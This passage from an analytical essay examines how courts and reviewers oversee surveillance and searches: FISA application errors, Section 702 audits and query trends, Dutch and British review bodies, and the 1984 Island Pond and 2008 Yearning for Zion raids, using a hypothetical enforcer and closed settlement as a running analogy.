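The Inspector General then looked for similar problems in 29 of the more than 700 applications concerning US persons that eight FBI field offices had submitted in five years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) reported the first results. The FBI could not find the Woods File for four applications, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained statements that the file contradicted, did not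 support or did not clearly support. They averaged about 20 such statements each, and one had about 65.

Many of these problems came from poor record-keeping. By the time of the full audit in 2021, the Justice Department had reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court and classed four as material. In another 209 instances, the FBI eventually found supporting documents elsewhere. In an inventory of more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 had a Woods File that was missing, destroyed or incomplete.

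The Page review found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications, while the later audit found only four material errors in 29. The Page case may have been exceptionally bad. The department also judged the importance of the errors in its own applications, which may have kept the second figure low. The bigger problem with comparing the two figures is that the auditors checked statements in the applications against the documents behind them, but did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out. That check would have missed most of what was damaging in the Page case.

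Suppose the woman who left the closed settlement says that the elders keep people inside. The enforcer also has gate logs showing that thirty members went to town last month and came back, but its application to enter the settlement describes only her account. The application would pass a check like the Woods Procedures because a signed record supports what it says she reported. The judge would then see a consistent file that supports probable cause and could not learn about the logs by reading it.

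A careful judge can ask questions, but the answers come from the people who wrote the application, and the judge has to suspect that something is missing before asking about it. In the Page case, even the senior Justice Department officials who approved the applications did not know what investigators had left out.

Someone with access to the enforcer's whole file could have noticed the omission, as could a representative of the settlement who knew that members went to town. The Inspector General had that kind of access to the FBI's files but reviewed the Page case only after the surveillance had ended.

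The FBI and the Justice Department already had a form of later review, but they made little use of it. Each year, FBI lawyers in the field offices and Justice Department lawyers checked a sample of approved applications. The Inspector General examined their reports on 42 applications and found that they recorded about 390 problems, affecting 39 of the applications. The reports identified none of the problems as material, but about 250 came from FBI reviews that the Justice Department lawyers who judge materiality had not formally received. The field offices knew in advance which applications reviewers would check and had time to collect the supporting documents. FBI headquarters never analysed the combined results, which would have shown that the Woods Procedures were not working.

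The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 addressed omissions from surveillance applications. Every application must now be certified as accurate and complete, and must disclose any potentially exculpatory information known to the applicant that is not merely repetitive. An application to renew surveillance of a US person must summarize what the earlier surveillance produced. The law also requires discipline for government employees who intentionally mislead the court. These rules give agents a stronger reason to disclose facts that weaken their case, but the judge still cannot tell from an application whether its author has obeyed them.

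### Clarke's defence and the critics

Clarke published his essay before any of this came to light. He was responding to critics who treated the court's near-perfect approval rate as proof that it did nothing. He answered that the government holds back requests it thinks it would lose, because after tens of thousands of applications its lawyers know what the court expects. The same reasoning applies to police warrants.

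The preliminary review explains why the approval rate is close to 100 percent rather than just high. Suppose the government has 100 requests that each have a 90 percent chance of success. It would probably file them all and lose about ten. If the judge first indicates which ones are going to fail, the government can improve or drop those ten, and the court will approve every final application. The court did use the preliminary review in this way. Its presiding judge reported that, over three months in 2013, 24.4 percent of matters involved substantive changes as a result of the court's questions or actions.

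Clarke also found similar approval rates outside the FISC. Courts approved 99.93 percent of the 50,419 ordinary criminal wiretaps that state and federal agencies requested between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, federal judges approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let police delay telling the target. Clarke used these figures to argue against two other explanations of the FISC's record. James Carr, a former FISC judge, had attributed it to the low standard of probable cause in FISA cases, but requests for criminal wiretaps and delayed notice have to meet other or additional requirements and succeed just as often. Other commentators had pointed out that most FISC judges were appointed by Republican presidents, but the judges who rule on criminal wiretaps are politically more mixed and also approve nearly every request.

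The comparison disproves the claim, which Clarke quotes from a 2007 article by Theodore Ruger, that the government's success at the FISC was unparalleled in any other American court. It does not show that the FISC was careful, because judges may also approve criminal wiretaps without much scrutiny. Clarke accepts this objection, but says it applies to ex parte proceedings in general. Prosecutors usually use the results of a criminal wiretap at trial, where the defendant can challenge the wiretap, so agents have another reason to be careful. FISA surveillance rarely leads to such a challenge, so FISA targets are worse off if judges miss equally many bad requests in both systems.

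The figures from the courts' office partly support Clarke, but they suggest a different reason for the court's record. If government lawyers could predict the judges' views as well as he assumes, few of their proposals would need changing, yet in 2025 the judges changed or refused 39 percent. The court's standards may be hard to predict, or the lawyers may ask for more than they expect to get, since they lose little if a draft fails in the preliminary review. Either way, the judges' corrections to drafts explain much of the nearly perfect record of final applications.

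Clarke also assumes that the government forgoes surveillance when it does not apply to the court, but an approval rate cannot measure how often an executive bypasses the court. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration wiretapped Americans without asking the court, under a secret programme called Stellarwind. After the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, James Robertson, one of the FISC's judges, resigned in protest.

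Critics have made better arguments than the one based on approval rates. Shackford, in *Rubber stumped*, argues that the court's reliance on inaccurate information from the officials it oversees is a worse problem than rubber-stamping. In 2009, for example, the court learned that the National Security Agency was searching telephone records with a list of 17,000 supposedly suspicious numbers, only about 2,000 of which had passed any kind of test. Mondale, Stein and Fisher (2016), in *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate*, argue that the court lost its neutral role during the war on terror. Walter Mondale had served on the Church committee as a senator before he became vice president, so he had seen why Congress created the court.

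Clarke himself considered the court's secrecy and one-sided hearings reasonable concerns, and wanted critics to concentrate on them. The Page case also shows a limit to his argument. Government lawyers do screen out applications that a judge would find unconvincing, as they did in August 2016. But this screening favors applications that look strong, and an application can look strong because its author left out facts that would weaken it.

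### Advisers who argue the other side

Until 2015 the law did not provide a way for the court to invite outsiders to comment on the government's applications. The law that created the new statistics also allowed the court to appoint an *amicus curiae* (Latin for "friend of the court", plural *amici*), an outside expert in privacy, intelligence or communications technology. The court must appoint one if an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in any other case. The 2024 law added a similar requirement for reviews of the Section 702 programme, with an exception if the appointment would cause undue delay.

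The court does not often appoint these advisers. In 2024 the FISC and its court of review made seven appointments, involving five people, while the FISC received 352 applications, not counting those for Section 702. Even if each appointment was for a different application, advisers took part in only 2 percent of them. The true share is probably lower, because the courts' office counts two advisers in one case as two appointments, and some appointments may have been for Section 702. The courts did not refuse to appoint an adviser in any case where the law called for one. The government can also avoid an adviser by withdrawing or rewriting a proposal that raises a new legal question, but the office recorded no cases in 2024 in which it did so after the court mentioned a possible appointment.

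The known appointments of advisers concern large programmes and new legal questions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) names two advisers for the 2025 review of Section 702, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo. Another appointment led to a March 2020 opinion on the meaning of "facility", which also mattered in the refusal of January 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the advisers in the 2020 matter were David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, and Ben Johnson, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency. They argued for a narrow reading that would have limited what the government could monitor, but the court allowed the surveillance.

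The government won one of these two cases about facilities and lost the other, with an adviser involved in both. Two cases are too few to show whether the advisers made a difference, since the judges might have decided the same way without them. Clarke predicted in 2014 that an occasional opponent in the most significant cases would not change the approval rate much, because most applications are routine. The small number of appointments is consistent with that prediction. Judges must have made most of their 2024 changes to proposals in cases without an adviser.

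An adviser on new legal questions would probably not have helped Carter Page, because the legal test in his case was familiar and the problem was with the facts. The 2024 law goes further by requiring the court to appoint attorneys to review applications for electronic surveillance. If these attorneys see only the application, they can look for gaps in the argument, as the court's staff attorneys already do. They would need access to the FBI's files to discover that another agency had vouched for part of a target's story.

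## What happens when approval covers a whole programme and single acts are checked later?

An independent body that cannot examine every act can still approve the rules for a class of acts. The enforcer then decides each case itself, and reviewers look at some or all of its decisions afterwards. American courts accepted this kind of approval for housing inspections in 1967. Congress applied it to foreign surveillance in 2008, on a far larger scale, and the compliance reports since then provide a long record of which problems later checks find and how slowly they find them.

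### Inspecting a neighbourhood

In 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector made a routine annual visit to an apartment building and learned that Roland Camara was living in the back of the ground floor he leased. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) the Supreme Court sided with him, holding that an inspector needs a warrant if the occupant refuses entry and there is no emergency.

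The justices then had to decide what would justify a warrant. An inspector rarely has evidence about a particular home, since problems such as faulty wiring aren't visible from the street. The Court therefore let magistrates approve an inspection if the city has reasonable standards for choosing an area and the home meets them. The city may base these standards on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood. The Court accepted this weaker test partly because an inspector who checks wiring intrudes less than a police officer who searches for evidence of a crime.

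Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, predicted that magistrates would routinely sign "boxcar warrants", printed in pads with a blank for the street number. A magistrate who signs one learns almost nothing about the home, but the warrant still stops inspectors from choosing homes arbitrarily and lets the occupant see what the inspectors may do inside.

For the closed settlement, a programme approval might let the enforcer inspect the gate logs of every community with more than a hundred members once a year. The enforcer would not need testimony from the woman who left, and the elders could not complain that it had singled them out. This approval protects the elders because it leaves very little to the enforcer's judgment. An approval to inspect any community that the enforcer reasonably believes is holding people would protect them much less, because it would leave nearly everything to the enforcer's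 judgment.

### One year's approval, 349,823 targets

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which leaves much to judgment, lets the government collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad through American communications companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes the yearly procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification for each kind of intelligence they want (currently foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking). They also send rules on whom the agencies may target, how they must handle what they collect and when they may search it. The court checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment and considers how well the agencies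 have followed earlier rules. Its approval lasts for up to a year.

Analysts then choose the targets. They must write down their reason for believing that each person is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or receive intelligence of an approved kind. No judge sees these reasons, but Justice Department lawyers later review the choices of the National Security Agency (NSA). According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a year in which the court issued two orders approving certifications. Where the law required probable cause for each target, the court issued 278 orders covering about 606 targets.

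Reviewing rules can be efficient. In February 2025 the court refused the government's first certification on drug trafficking because the rules for the NSA and the CIA did not spell out the stricter standard the statute sets for information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them seven weeks later. The correction applied to every later target and search under that certification, whereas a judge who narrows one wiretap order protects only the people on that line.

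The choice of targets seems to have followed the rules closely. The government reports a compliance rate of at least 99.82 percent for the NSA from 2021 to 2024. An error rate of 0.18 percent in 2025 would still mean about 630 people targeted by mistake. Because the targets are foreigners under secret surveillance and are unlikely ever to complain, the compliance rate reflects only the mistakes that the agencies and their official reviewers noticed.

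### What the audits found

The worst breaches happened after collection. When an American writes to a target, the message goes into the government's databases, and analysts can search for it by the American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find it, and design the search to return little else. The FBI receives material from only about 3 percent of targets, but its work is mostly domestic, so it has more occasion to search for Americans.

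Until 2024 the FBI relied on later review for most of these searches, while the NSA's lawyers had to approve the agency's search terms for Americans beforehand. Justice Department auditors visited some FBI field offices each year and usually checked about 90 days of searches at each. Some smaller offices saw an auditor only once in four years. The main failures came to light at very different speeds:

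| Failure | Who found it | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA searches for Americans in data where the rules forbade them | The NSA's internal reviewers | Rule from 2011; court told in 2016 | NSA ended the type of collection involved in 2017 |
| FBI batches of searches without enough justification | Justice Department auditors | Tens of thousands of searches identified from 2019 to 2021 | A lawyer must approve large batches from 2021, all batches from 2023 |
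| FBI criminal searches that needed a court order and had none | The government, which reported a handful | Rule from 2018; no application by September 2023 | Congress banned most such searches in 2024 |
| An FBI filter that ran searches without recording them as such | Justice Department auditors | In use from 2014; spotted in August 2024 | FBI switched it off in February 2025, then rebuilt it |

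A batch lets an analyst run many searches with a single justification, such as all the numbers in a captured terrorist's phone. One bad decision can affect thousands of people. A court opinion released in 2023 describes a batch that covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst suspected foreign influence, but Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms were sufficiently connected to it. Breach totals for batches are also inflated, because auditors count every search in a batch as a breach if even one fails the test.

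The unused court order shows a risk of mixed systems. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get the court's permission before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. Five years later the FBI had never asked, although the government had reported several cases in which it should have. The court could be involved only if an analyst first recognized that a search fell under the rule.

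The filter, which let analysts narrow a list of results to one person's communications, lasted longest because nobody thought of it as a search. The auditors decided that, because of how the software worked, each use was a new search that should have been recorded and, if the person was American, justified separately. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thinks the harm to privacy was probably small, since the filter nearly always returned messages that the analyst had already retrieved. But nobody can count how often analysts used it. Auditors working from a log of searches cannot find those missing from it, and the use of the filter was discovered during a visit to a field office.

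Yearly renewal gave the court some leverage. After the NSA's disclosure in 2016, the court delayed its renewal decision, and the agency stopped the collection that had caused the problem. The court criticized the FBI's searches and demanded reports, but it kept approving the programme. Refusing renewal would have deprived the government of intelligence from every target, most of whom had nothing to do with the FBI's mistakes, so it was a hard penalty to use. The court could also order narrower changes, and often did.

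### Why the FBI searches less

The number of searches about Americans has since fallen steeply. Both columns count distinct search terms, and the FBI's years run from December to November:

| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

ODNI attributes the FBI's lower numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to greater caution among its staff. The FBI introduced penalties for careless searches in June 2023. From September, analysts had to write their justification before the search and get a lawyer's approval for every batch. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American, except in emergencies, and required the Justice Department to audit all of these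 searches within 180 days.

It is impossible to say how much each rule contributed, because advance permission and later review became stricter together. The biggest proportional fall, 90 percent, came in the year that began in December 2023, when the written justifications were new and the approvals and full audits started. The evidence for advance permission is better for batches, where auditors have found only a few bad searches since every batch has needed a lawyer. Even there, the FBI had already changed its software in 2021 so that analysts had to choose to include Section 702 data, which earlier searches had covered by default.

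Some of the searches that analysts stopped running may have been justified. Justice Department officials suggested to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that analysts were put off by the long form, tired of audits or afraid of discipline for a simple mistake. Some analysts reportedly read through the collected messages by hand instead, which would be slow and might expose more private material than a search does, without adding to the count of searches. These accounts are anecdotal, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied the decline, so nobody knows how many threats, if any, were missed as searches fell.

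Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center, argued that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the real number might be much higher. The filter supports the claim about untracked searches, but it can hardly explain the whole fall in the count unless analysts suddenly began to use it far more often.

The rise in 2025 may have little to do with investigators' habits. The FBI gave no reason for it in its letter to Congress, The Record reported. But batch searches rose from 673 to 3,486, which is more than the total rose. The FBI also ran 1,081 searches for material that the government had to produce in court cases, and some of it may have helped defendants. In 2024 it ran only 114 searches for evidence of crimes. These figures include repeats and the total does not, so they cannot simply be subtracted from it.

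Requiring a senior official's approval did not reduce every kind of search. FBI lawyers must approve searches about religious figures, and the deputy director must approve those about politicians and journalists. These sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and to staff knowing the rules better.

Auditors found that 98.66 percent of the searches about Americans in the year after the 2024 law followed all the rules. That figure is more reliable than earlier ones, which came from samples. In one six-month sample, a single analyst's misunderstanding raised the error rate from 1.61 to 5.29 percent. But the full audits cover only the searches that the FBI itself identifies as being about Americans. A supervisor or lawyer now checks each search beforehand and two auditors check it afterwards, and all three work for the FBI or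 the Justice Department.

Outside oversight has weakened in the meantime. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one. The board's staff wrote its 2026 report, and the board had too few members to vote on it.

### The lapse and the warrant dispute

Section 702 also has an expiry date, which forces Congress to reconsider the programme every few years. In June 2026 Congress failed to agree on a renewal, and the law lapsed on the 12th. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports that Republicans who wanted changes defected, and Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that a short extension failed in the House six days later.

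Collection has continued regardless. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March. Until the orders expire, the court keeps its oversight role and companies must still comply. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

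After that, the government would generally need an order based on probable cause for each target, and it could not get orders for anything like 349,823 people. Two Republican committee chairmen have already asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. If permission becomes too hard to get, the government may look for a way to act without it, as the Bush administration did after 2001.

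Members of Congress disagree mainly about the searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FBI to get a warrant before it can look at Americans' communications (EFF, 2026). The House rejected a warrant requirement in April 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212, and a bill now in the Senate would introduce one. Supporters point out that the court approves only the general rules, so no judge considers whether there is good reason to read a particular American's messages.

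A warrant rule would mean a lot of work for the court. In 2025 the FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans, about 29 times the number of final applications the court handled for ordinary surveillance and physical searches. Some searches could never meet the test of probable cause. The FBI used 786 terms mainly to protect the American concerned, who might be the victim of a foreign cyberattack, for instance, rather than a foreign agent. A warrant rule would need an exception for such cases, perhaps based on the person's consent. The rule would better suit the 3,934 terms that concerned the target or subject of an FBI investigation, since investigators are more likely to have evidence to show a judge in those cases.

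Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Democrats won both chambers in November. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, expects next year's Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, leaves open whether the defence bill will include the programme. It adds that the proposed warrants would protect only Americans, so agencies could still search for foreigners without one.

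### Two reviewers in the Netherlands

The Dutch system gives the two checks to different bodies. Under a law that took effect in 2018, a minister must approve the use of intrusive powers such as hacking or tapping an internet cable. A three-member board known as the TIB, made up mostly of former judges, must then find the approval lawful before the intelligence services can act. Another body, the CTIVD, supervises operations while they run and investigates them afterwards. At first its supervisors could criticize an operation but not stop it.

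The intelligence services complained that this was too slow against state hackers, who switch servers quickly. A temporary law in force since July 2024 applies to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. Once the TIB has approved an operation against a hacking group, the services can follow the group to a new server without asking the TIB again. They report each new server to the CTIVD, which can now order them to stop and delete what they collected. The law also moved the assessment of technical risks in hacking operations from the TIB to the CTIVD. Ministers can appeal either body's rulings to the country's highest administrative court.

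Bert Hubert, a technical expert on the TIB, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. His worry is easy to understand, since a stop order comes only after the services have entered the server, which may belong to somebody unconnected to the hackers. But the lawmakers gave the later reviewer binding powers along with more work, which the Americans have not done with the FBI's auditors. Outsiders have little evidence on whether this was a good exchange, because the operations are secret and the law is recent.

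The Dutch approach would suit some of the enforcer's work in the closed settlement. If a reviewer has approved inspecting the gate logs and the elders move them to another computer, the enforcer could inspect them there and report the move at once. The reviewer's original reasons would still apply, though they would not extend to reading the members' letters as well.

### The British double lock

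Britain requires two approvals for the most intrusive surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner has up to three working days to rule on it. This "double lock" leaves the policy judgment with an elected politician and adds a check by a judge who doesn't answer to the government.

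The commissioners refuse only a tiny share of the thousands of warrants they see each year. As with American judges, that rate alone does not show how careful they are. They review the minister's reasons rather than deciding the case from scratch, which makes refusal less likely.

A failure at MI5, the domestic security service, is more informative than the refusal rate. In 2019 MI5 told the commissioners' office that it had serious problems with how it stored and deleted intercepted data. Adrian Fulford, who headed the office, concluded that the explanations the commissioners had received when they approved warrants could not be reconciled with what MI5 had known for a long time. In 2023 a tribunal traced serious failings back to 2014 and found that home secretaries had approved warrants without making adequate enquiries. Both the home secretaries and the commissioners had relied on MI5's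 own account of how it handled data.

Fulford's office both approves warrants and inspects the agencies, so it could act on what it had learned. It put MI5 in what he called "special measures" and demanded more proof before approving further warrants. The Dutch bodies would have to pass such findings to each other. But giving one reviewer both jobs has a weakness, because an inspection that uncovers a bad warrant may also uncover the reviewer's own mistake.

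British law also has a counterpart to the warrant rule that divides Congress. The agencies can intercept foreign communications in bulk under a single warrant, which covers a whole programme. If an analyst wants to read the intercepted messages of somebody known to be in Britain, the agency generally needs a separate warrant, approved by both a minister and a judicial commissioner. Reading the messages must be necessary and proportionate. Unlike probable cause, that test could allow a search to protect a victim.

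## What has happened when authorities raided religious communities?

An enforcer of a pluralist framework might also have to enter a community and take people out of it, whereas surveillance agencies mostly read messages and records from a distance. The closest human examples are raids on religious groups that kept apart from their neighbours. In each of two such raids, in Vermont in 1984 and in Texas in 2008, a judge signed a warrant, officials took away more than a hundred children, and other judges sent them home. Both states had serious reasons to think that adults were abusing some of the children.

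### Island Pond, Vermont, 1984

The Northeast Kingdom Community Church, now called the Twelve Tribes, came to the village of Island Pond in 1978. Its members lived in shared houses, schooled their own children and hit disobedient ones with thin wooden rods, because they believed the Bible told them to. Bazilchuk (2000) explains in *The raid revisited* that nobody disputed the use of rods, only how hard and how long the adults used them.

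Kent (2010), in *House of Judah, the Northeast Kingdom Community, and 'the Jonestown Problem'*, collects the state's evidence and argues that other scholars have played it down. In 1983 a thirteen-year-old girl told the police that church adults had whipped her on and off for seven hours. Her parents, who were in the house, confirmed this, though the family later changed important parts of its account. A doctor found scars on her legs that fitted her story. A member's wife gave the police seven photographs of injured children, including a baby in nappies.

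The state had already tried gentler methods without success. Vermont's social services commissioner, John Burchard, listed eleven occasions since 1982 on which members had refused to cooperate with state agencies. The church had registered only three births in five years, so officials did not know the children's names. A later article published by CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions, describes a last attempt three days before the raid. Its author, a public defender who joined the church, is openly partisan but quotes the court papers at length. A juvenile court summoned seven church leaders and told them to name the children in their households. They replied that they could speak only for their own families, and spent a few hours in jail for contempt. The judge reportedly told the state that it could not go ahead without evidence about specific, named children.

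Another judge, Joseph Wolchik, signed the search warrant. According to *They're still at it!*, an editorial in the local weekly, the Barton Chronicle, he had reviewed a large collection of evidence and allegations. State investigators had interviewed former members in seven states and produced a 32-page affidavit, mostly about the community as a whole. The warrant covered twenty buildings, most of them homes, and allowed the police to take every child under eighteen, along with rods, medical supplies and all photographs, letters and records.

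At dawn on 22 June 1984, about 90 state troopers and 40 or 50 social workers (accounts differ) collected 112 children and took them to a courthouse about 20 miles away. The warrant did not allow the state to keep them, so the state asked a third judge, Frank Mahady, for a single order detaining all 112 without a hearing for the parents. Doctors and psychologists were waiting at a ski resort to examine the children for signs of abuse.

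Mahady refused to hear only one side, so he appointed lawyers for the parents and for the children and began hearing the cases one at a time. By about 9 p.m. he had dealt with some forty children, according to *Retrospective on 1984* (2005), an article by the same lawyer who wrote the CESNUR account. He then released the remaining sixty or so together, and by 11 the families were on a bus home.

Mahady gave his reasons in the District Court of Vermont's *In re Certain Children* (1984). The state's petition claimed only that all the children in the community "may be" in need of care. The state's lawyers admitted they could not document any act of abuse or neglect against any of the 112 children. They relied on evidence that adults had at some time abused other children there, and Mahady answered that the same was true of any town in Vermont.

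He also objected to the purpose of the detention. The state planned to return a child who showed no signs of abuse only if the parents gave the police certain information, which Mahady thought turned the children into evidence and hostages. Vermont's rules allowed a warrant to seize a person only if there was probable cause to arrest them or if somebody had kidnapped or unlawfully confined them. Such a rule would let an enforcer remove adults the elders of the closed settlement were holding against their will, but it would not cover children who lived there with willing parents.

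In a separate opinion, Mahady found the search warrant invalid as well and suggested it might set "a modern world record for generality". Wolchik's warrant required reason to think there was abuse somewhere in the community, while Mahady wanted proof about each child. Wolchik later said bad information had pressured him, according to the lawyer who joined the church. Governor Richard Snelling first said he would take the constitutional issue to the Vermont Supreme Court, then changed his mind. The Barton Chronicle points out that this left two judges of equal rank in disagreement, with no higher court ruling to settle it.

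### Yearning for Zion ranch, Texas, 2008

The Yearning for Zion ranch, 1,700 fenced acres near Eldorado, Texas, was home to members of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter Day Saints (FLDS), a polygamous sect. On 29 and 30 March 2008, a crisis hotline took six calls from someone who said she was a sixteen-year-old named Sarah. She said she was pregnant, had an eight-month-old baby, and was the fourth wife of a man at the ranch, Dale Barlow, who abused her. She said she wanted to escape but was afraid of what would happen if she was caught.

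According to Chief Justice Jones (2011) in *Michael Emack v. State*, a Texas Ranger then interviewed the hotline workers and learned that a Dale Barlow was on probation in Arizona for a conspiracy involving sex with a minor. At 5.50 p.m. on 3 April a judge signed a warrant for Barlow's arrest and for a search for records of Sarah's age, pregnancies and marriage. Minutes later the judge signed an order that gave child-protection caseworkers access to Sarah and her baby.

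Sarah did not exist, and the caller was Rozita Swinton, a woman in Colorado. The police did not discover this until 13 April. Barlow was in Arizona. Before the search began, a man who said he was Barlow had called the sheriff, who told him to contact his local police.

The caseworkers entered at about nine that evening and began interviewing every girl between seven and seventeen, although their order named only Sarah and her baby. Several girls said they had married adult men at the ranch and had children with them. The police found marriage records, and beds in the temple. On 6 April the Ranger obtained a second warrant, to search anywhere on the ranch for evidence of underage marriages and births. His application did not mention that nobody had found Sarah.

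The child-protection department, meanwhile, took all the children. It counted 468, though its final report covered 439, partly because some young women it had thought were minors turned out to be adults. As the Texas Supreme Court's *In re Texas Department of Family and Protective Services* explains, the department acted without a court order. Texas law allows this as a form of emergency authorization when a child is in immediate danger and there is no time to get an order. The department must then go to court at once, and the family must get a full hearing within fourteen days.

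A single hearing for all the children took place on 17 and 18 April. Lawyers filled a courtroom in San Angelo and overflowed into the city auditorium. At the end the judge left every child in state custody. Thirty-eight mothers asked the court of appeals to overrule her and return their 126 children, and it did so on 22 May.

The Volokh Conspiracy reprints much of the ruling, which found that the department had offered no evidence of physical danger to the boys or to the girls who had not reached puberty. Its only evidence about the older girls was that they lived among people who approved of early marriage. Investigators had identified five girls who were or had been pregnant, but none was a daughter of these mothers. The department had treated the whole ranch as one household, yet its own witnesses agreed that families lived separately and that some rejected polygamy and underage marriage.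 The department also had not looked for a way to protect the children without removing them.

The Texas Supreme Court agreed on 29 May, eight weeks after the raid. It pointed out that a judge could have ordered a suspected abuser to leave a child's home, or forbidden parents to take a child out of the area.

Three of the nine justices would have let the department keep the older girls. Justice Harriet O'Neill, who wrote for them, cited church records that listed two pregnant fifteen-year-olds and a girl who had conceived at thirteen. She thought the milder measures were impossible because a judge can't order an abuser out of a house without knowing who he is. Children had refused to give their parents' names or had lied about their own, and someone had shredded documents just before the officials arrived. But she agreed with the majority that the department had no grounds to remove the boys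 and younger girls.

The state did better in the criminal cases. Ten men from the ranch, including Michael Emack, asked a court to exclude the evidence from the searches and lost after a four-day hearing. Emack then pleaded no contest to sexually assaulting a child and was sentenced to seven years in prison. In 2011 Jones and two colleagues upheld his conviction without deciding whether the first warrant, which stemmed from a hoax, was valid. They held that the application for the second warrant would have been sufficient without anything the police saw during the first search, because it also relied on interviews with the girls and on an informer. Emack could not challenge the interviews because any rights the caseworkers had violated belonged to the girls. Courts also convicted other men who had joined the challenge.

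### Permission to enter and permission to remove

| | Island Pond, 1984 | Yearning for Zion, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved beforehand | Search of 20 buildings and collection of every child | Search for records, one arrest, and access to one girl and her baby |
| Named individuals in the request | None | Three for the entry; none for the removal, which nobody approved |
| Who spoke for the community before the raid | Nobody | Nobody |
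| First hearing afterwards | Same day, with lawyers for both parents and children, many cases heard singly | Two weeks later, with scores of lawyers, all cases heard together |
| Judge at that hearing | One who had not signed the warrant | The one who had signed it |
| First ruling for the families | Same day | Seven weeks later |

A judge can let officials enter a community if they are likely to find evidence there, but before letting them keep a child, a judge has to ask whether that child is in danger, whether the danger is urgent and whether a milder measure would be enough. Officials usually learn the answers to those questions only after they have entered. Wolchik allowed officials to collect children they could not name, so he could not have answered any of the questions about removal when he approved the warrant.

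The investigators in Texas had been on the ranch for three days when they applied for the second warrant. By then they knew of particular girls who said they had married adult men. They asked the judge for permission to seize marriage records, and could have asked her about those girls too. It is hard to see why there was time to get approval for the documents but not for the children.

But prior approval might not have changed much. The judge who would have heard the request upheld the whole removal after a two-day hearing, so she would probably have approved it in April. In Vermont, a judge approved the collection of the children, and the raid went ahead. Hearings for the families, before judges who had given no earlier approval, ended both removals. The choice of judge seems to have mattered a great deal in Vermont. The CESNUR article quotes Philip White, one of the state's lawyers, as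 saying he would have called off the raid if he had known Mahady was on the bench.

Two failures are poor evidence about how often advance approval works, since a raid that a judge refuses to allow rarely makes the news. But they do show that officials with a warrant to enter can go much further than the judge intended. Once inside the ranch, the caseworkers questioned dozens of people the order did not name and took hundreds of children it did not mention.

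### Evidence about a group

Both states used evidence about the group to justify removing each child. That reasoning is not always bad, and American courts accept a version of it for housing inspections. But an inspection takes about an hour and doesn't remove anyone from their home.

The Texas department's final report, from December 2008, gives a rough measure of how well membership in the group predicted abuse. According to CBS News, the department found that twelve girls had "spiritually" married adult men when they were between twelve and fifteen, and that seven of them had children. Deseret News' *FLDS report says 12 girls married underage* (2008) reports that 43 girls aged twelve to seventeen were on the ranch. Removing every child meant taking about 36 others for each girl in an underage marriage. Removing only the girls aged twelve to seventeen would have meant taking between two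 and three others for each. That is much closer to the line that O'Neill drew, though the department would still have wrongly removed most of those girls if marriage were the only ground.

The department also classed 262 other children as neglected because their parents had left them in a household where they knew of sexual abuse. This brought the number it counted as victims of abuse or neglect to 274 of the 439 children (62 percent). Whether the raid looks precise or reckless depends on whether this kind of neglect justifies taking a child away. It shows a failure to protect, but not the urgent physical danger that Texas law required. By the time of the report, only 15 children still had cases in court, according to StopVAW's *Texas, USA, State Department Report*.

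The figures also come from an agency that was defending itself. Reason's *Child Brides and Mass Kidnapping* notes that in May the department counted 31 underage girls who were pregnant or mothers, but its final report found seven.

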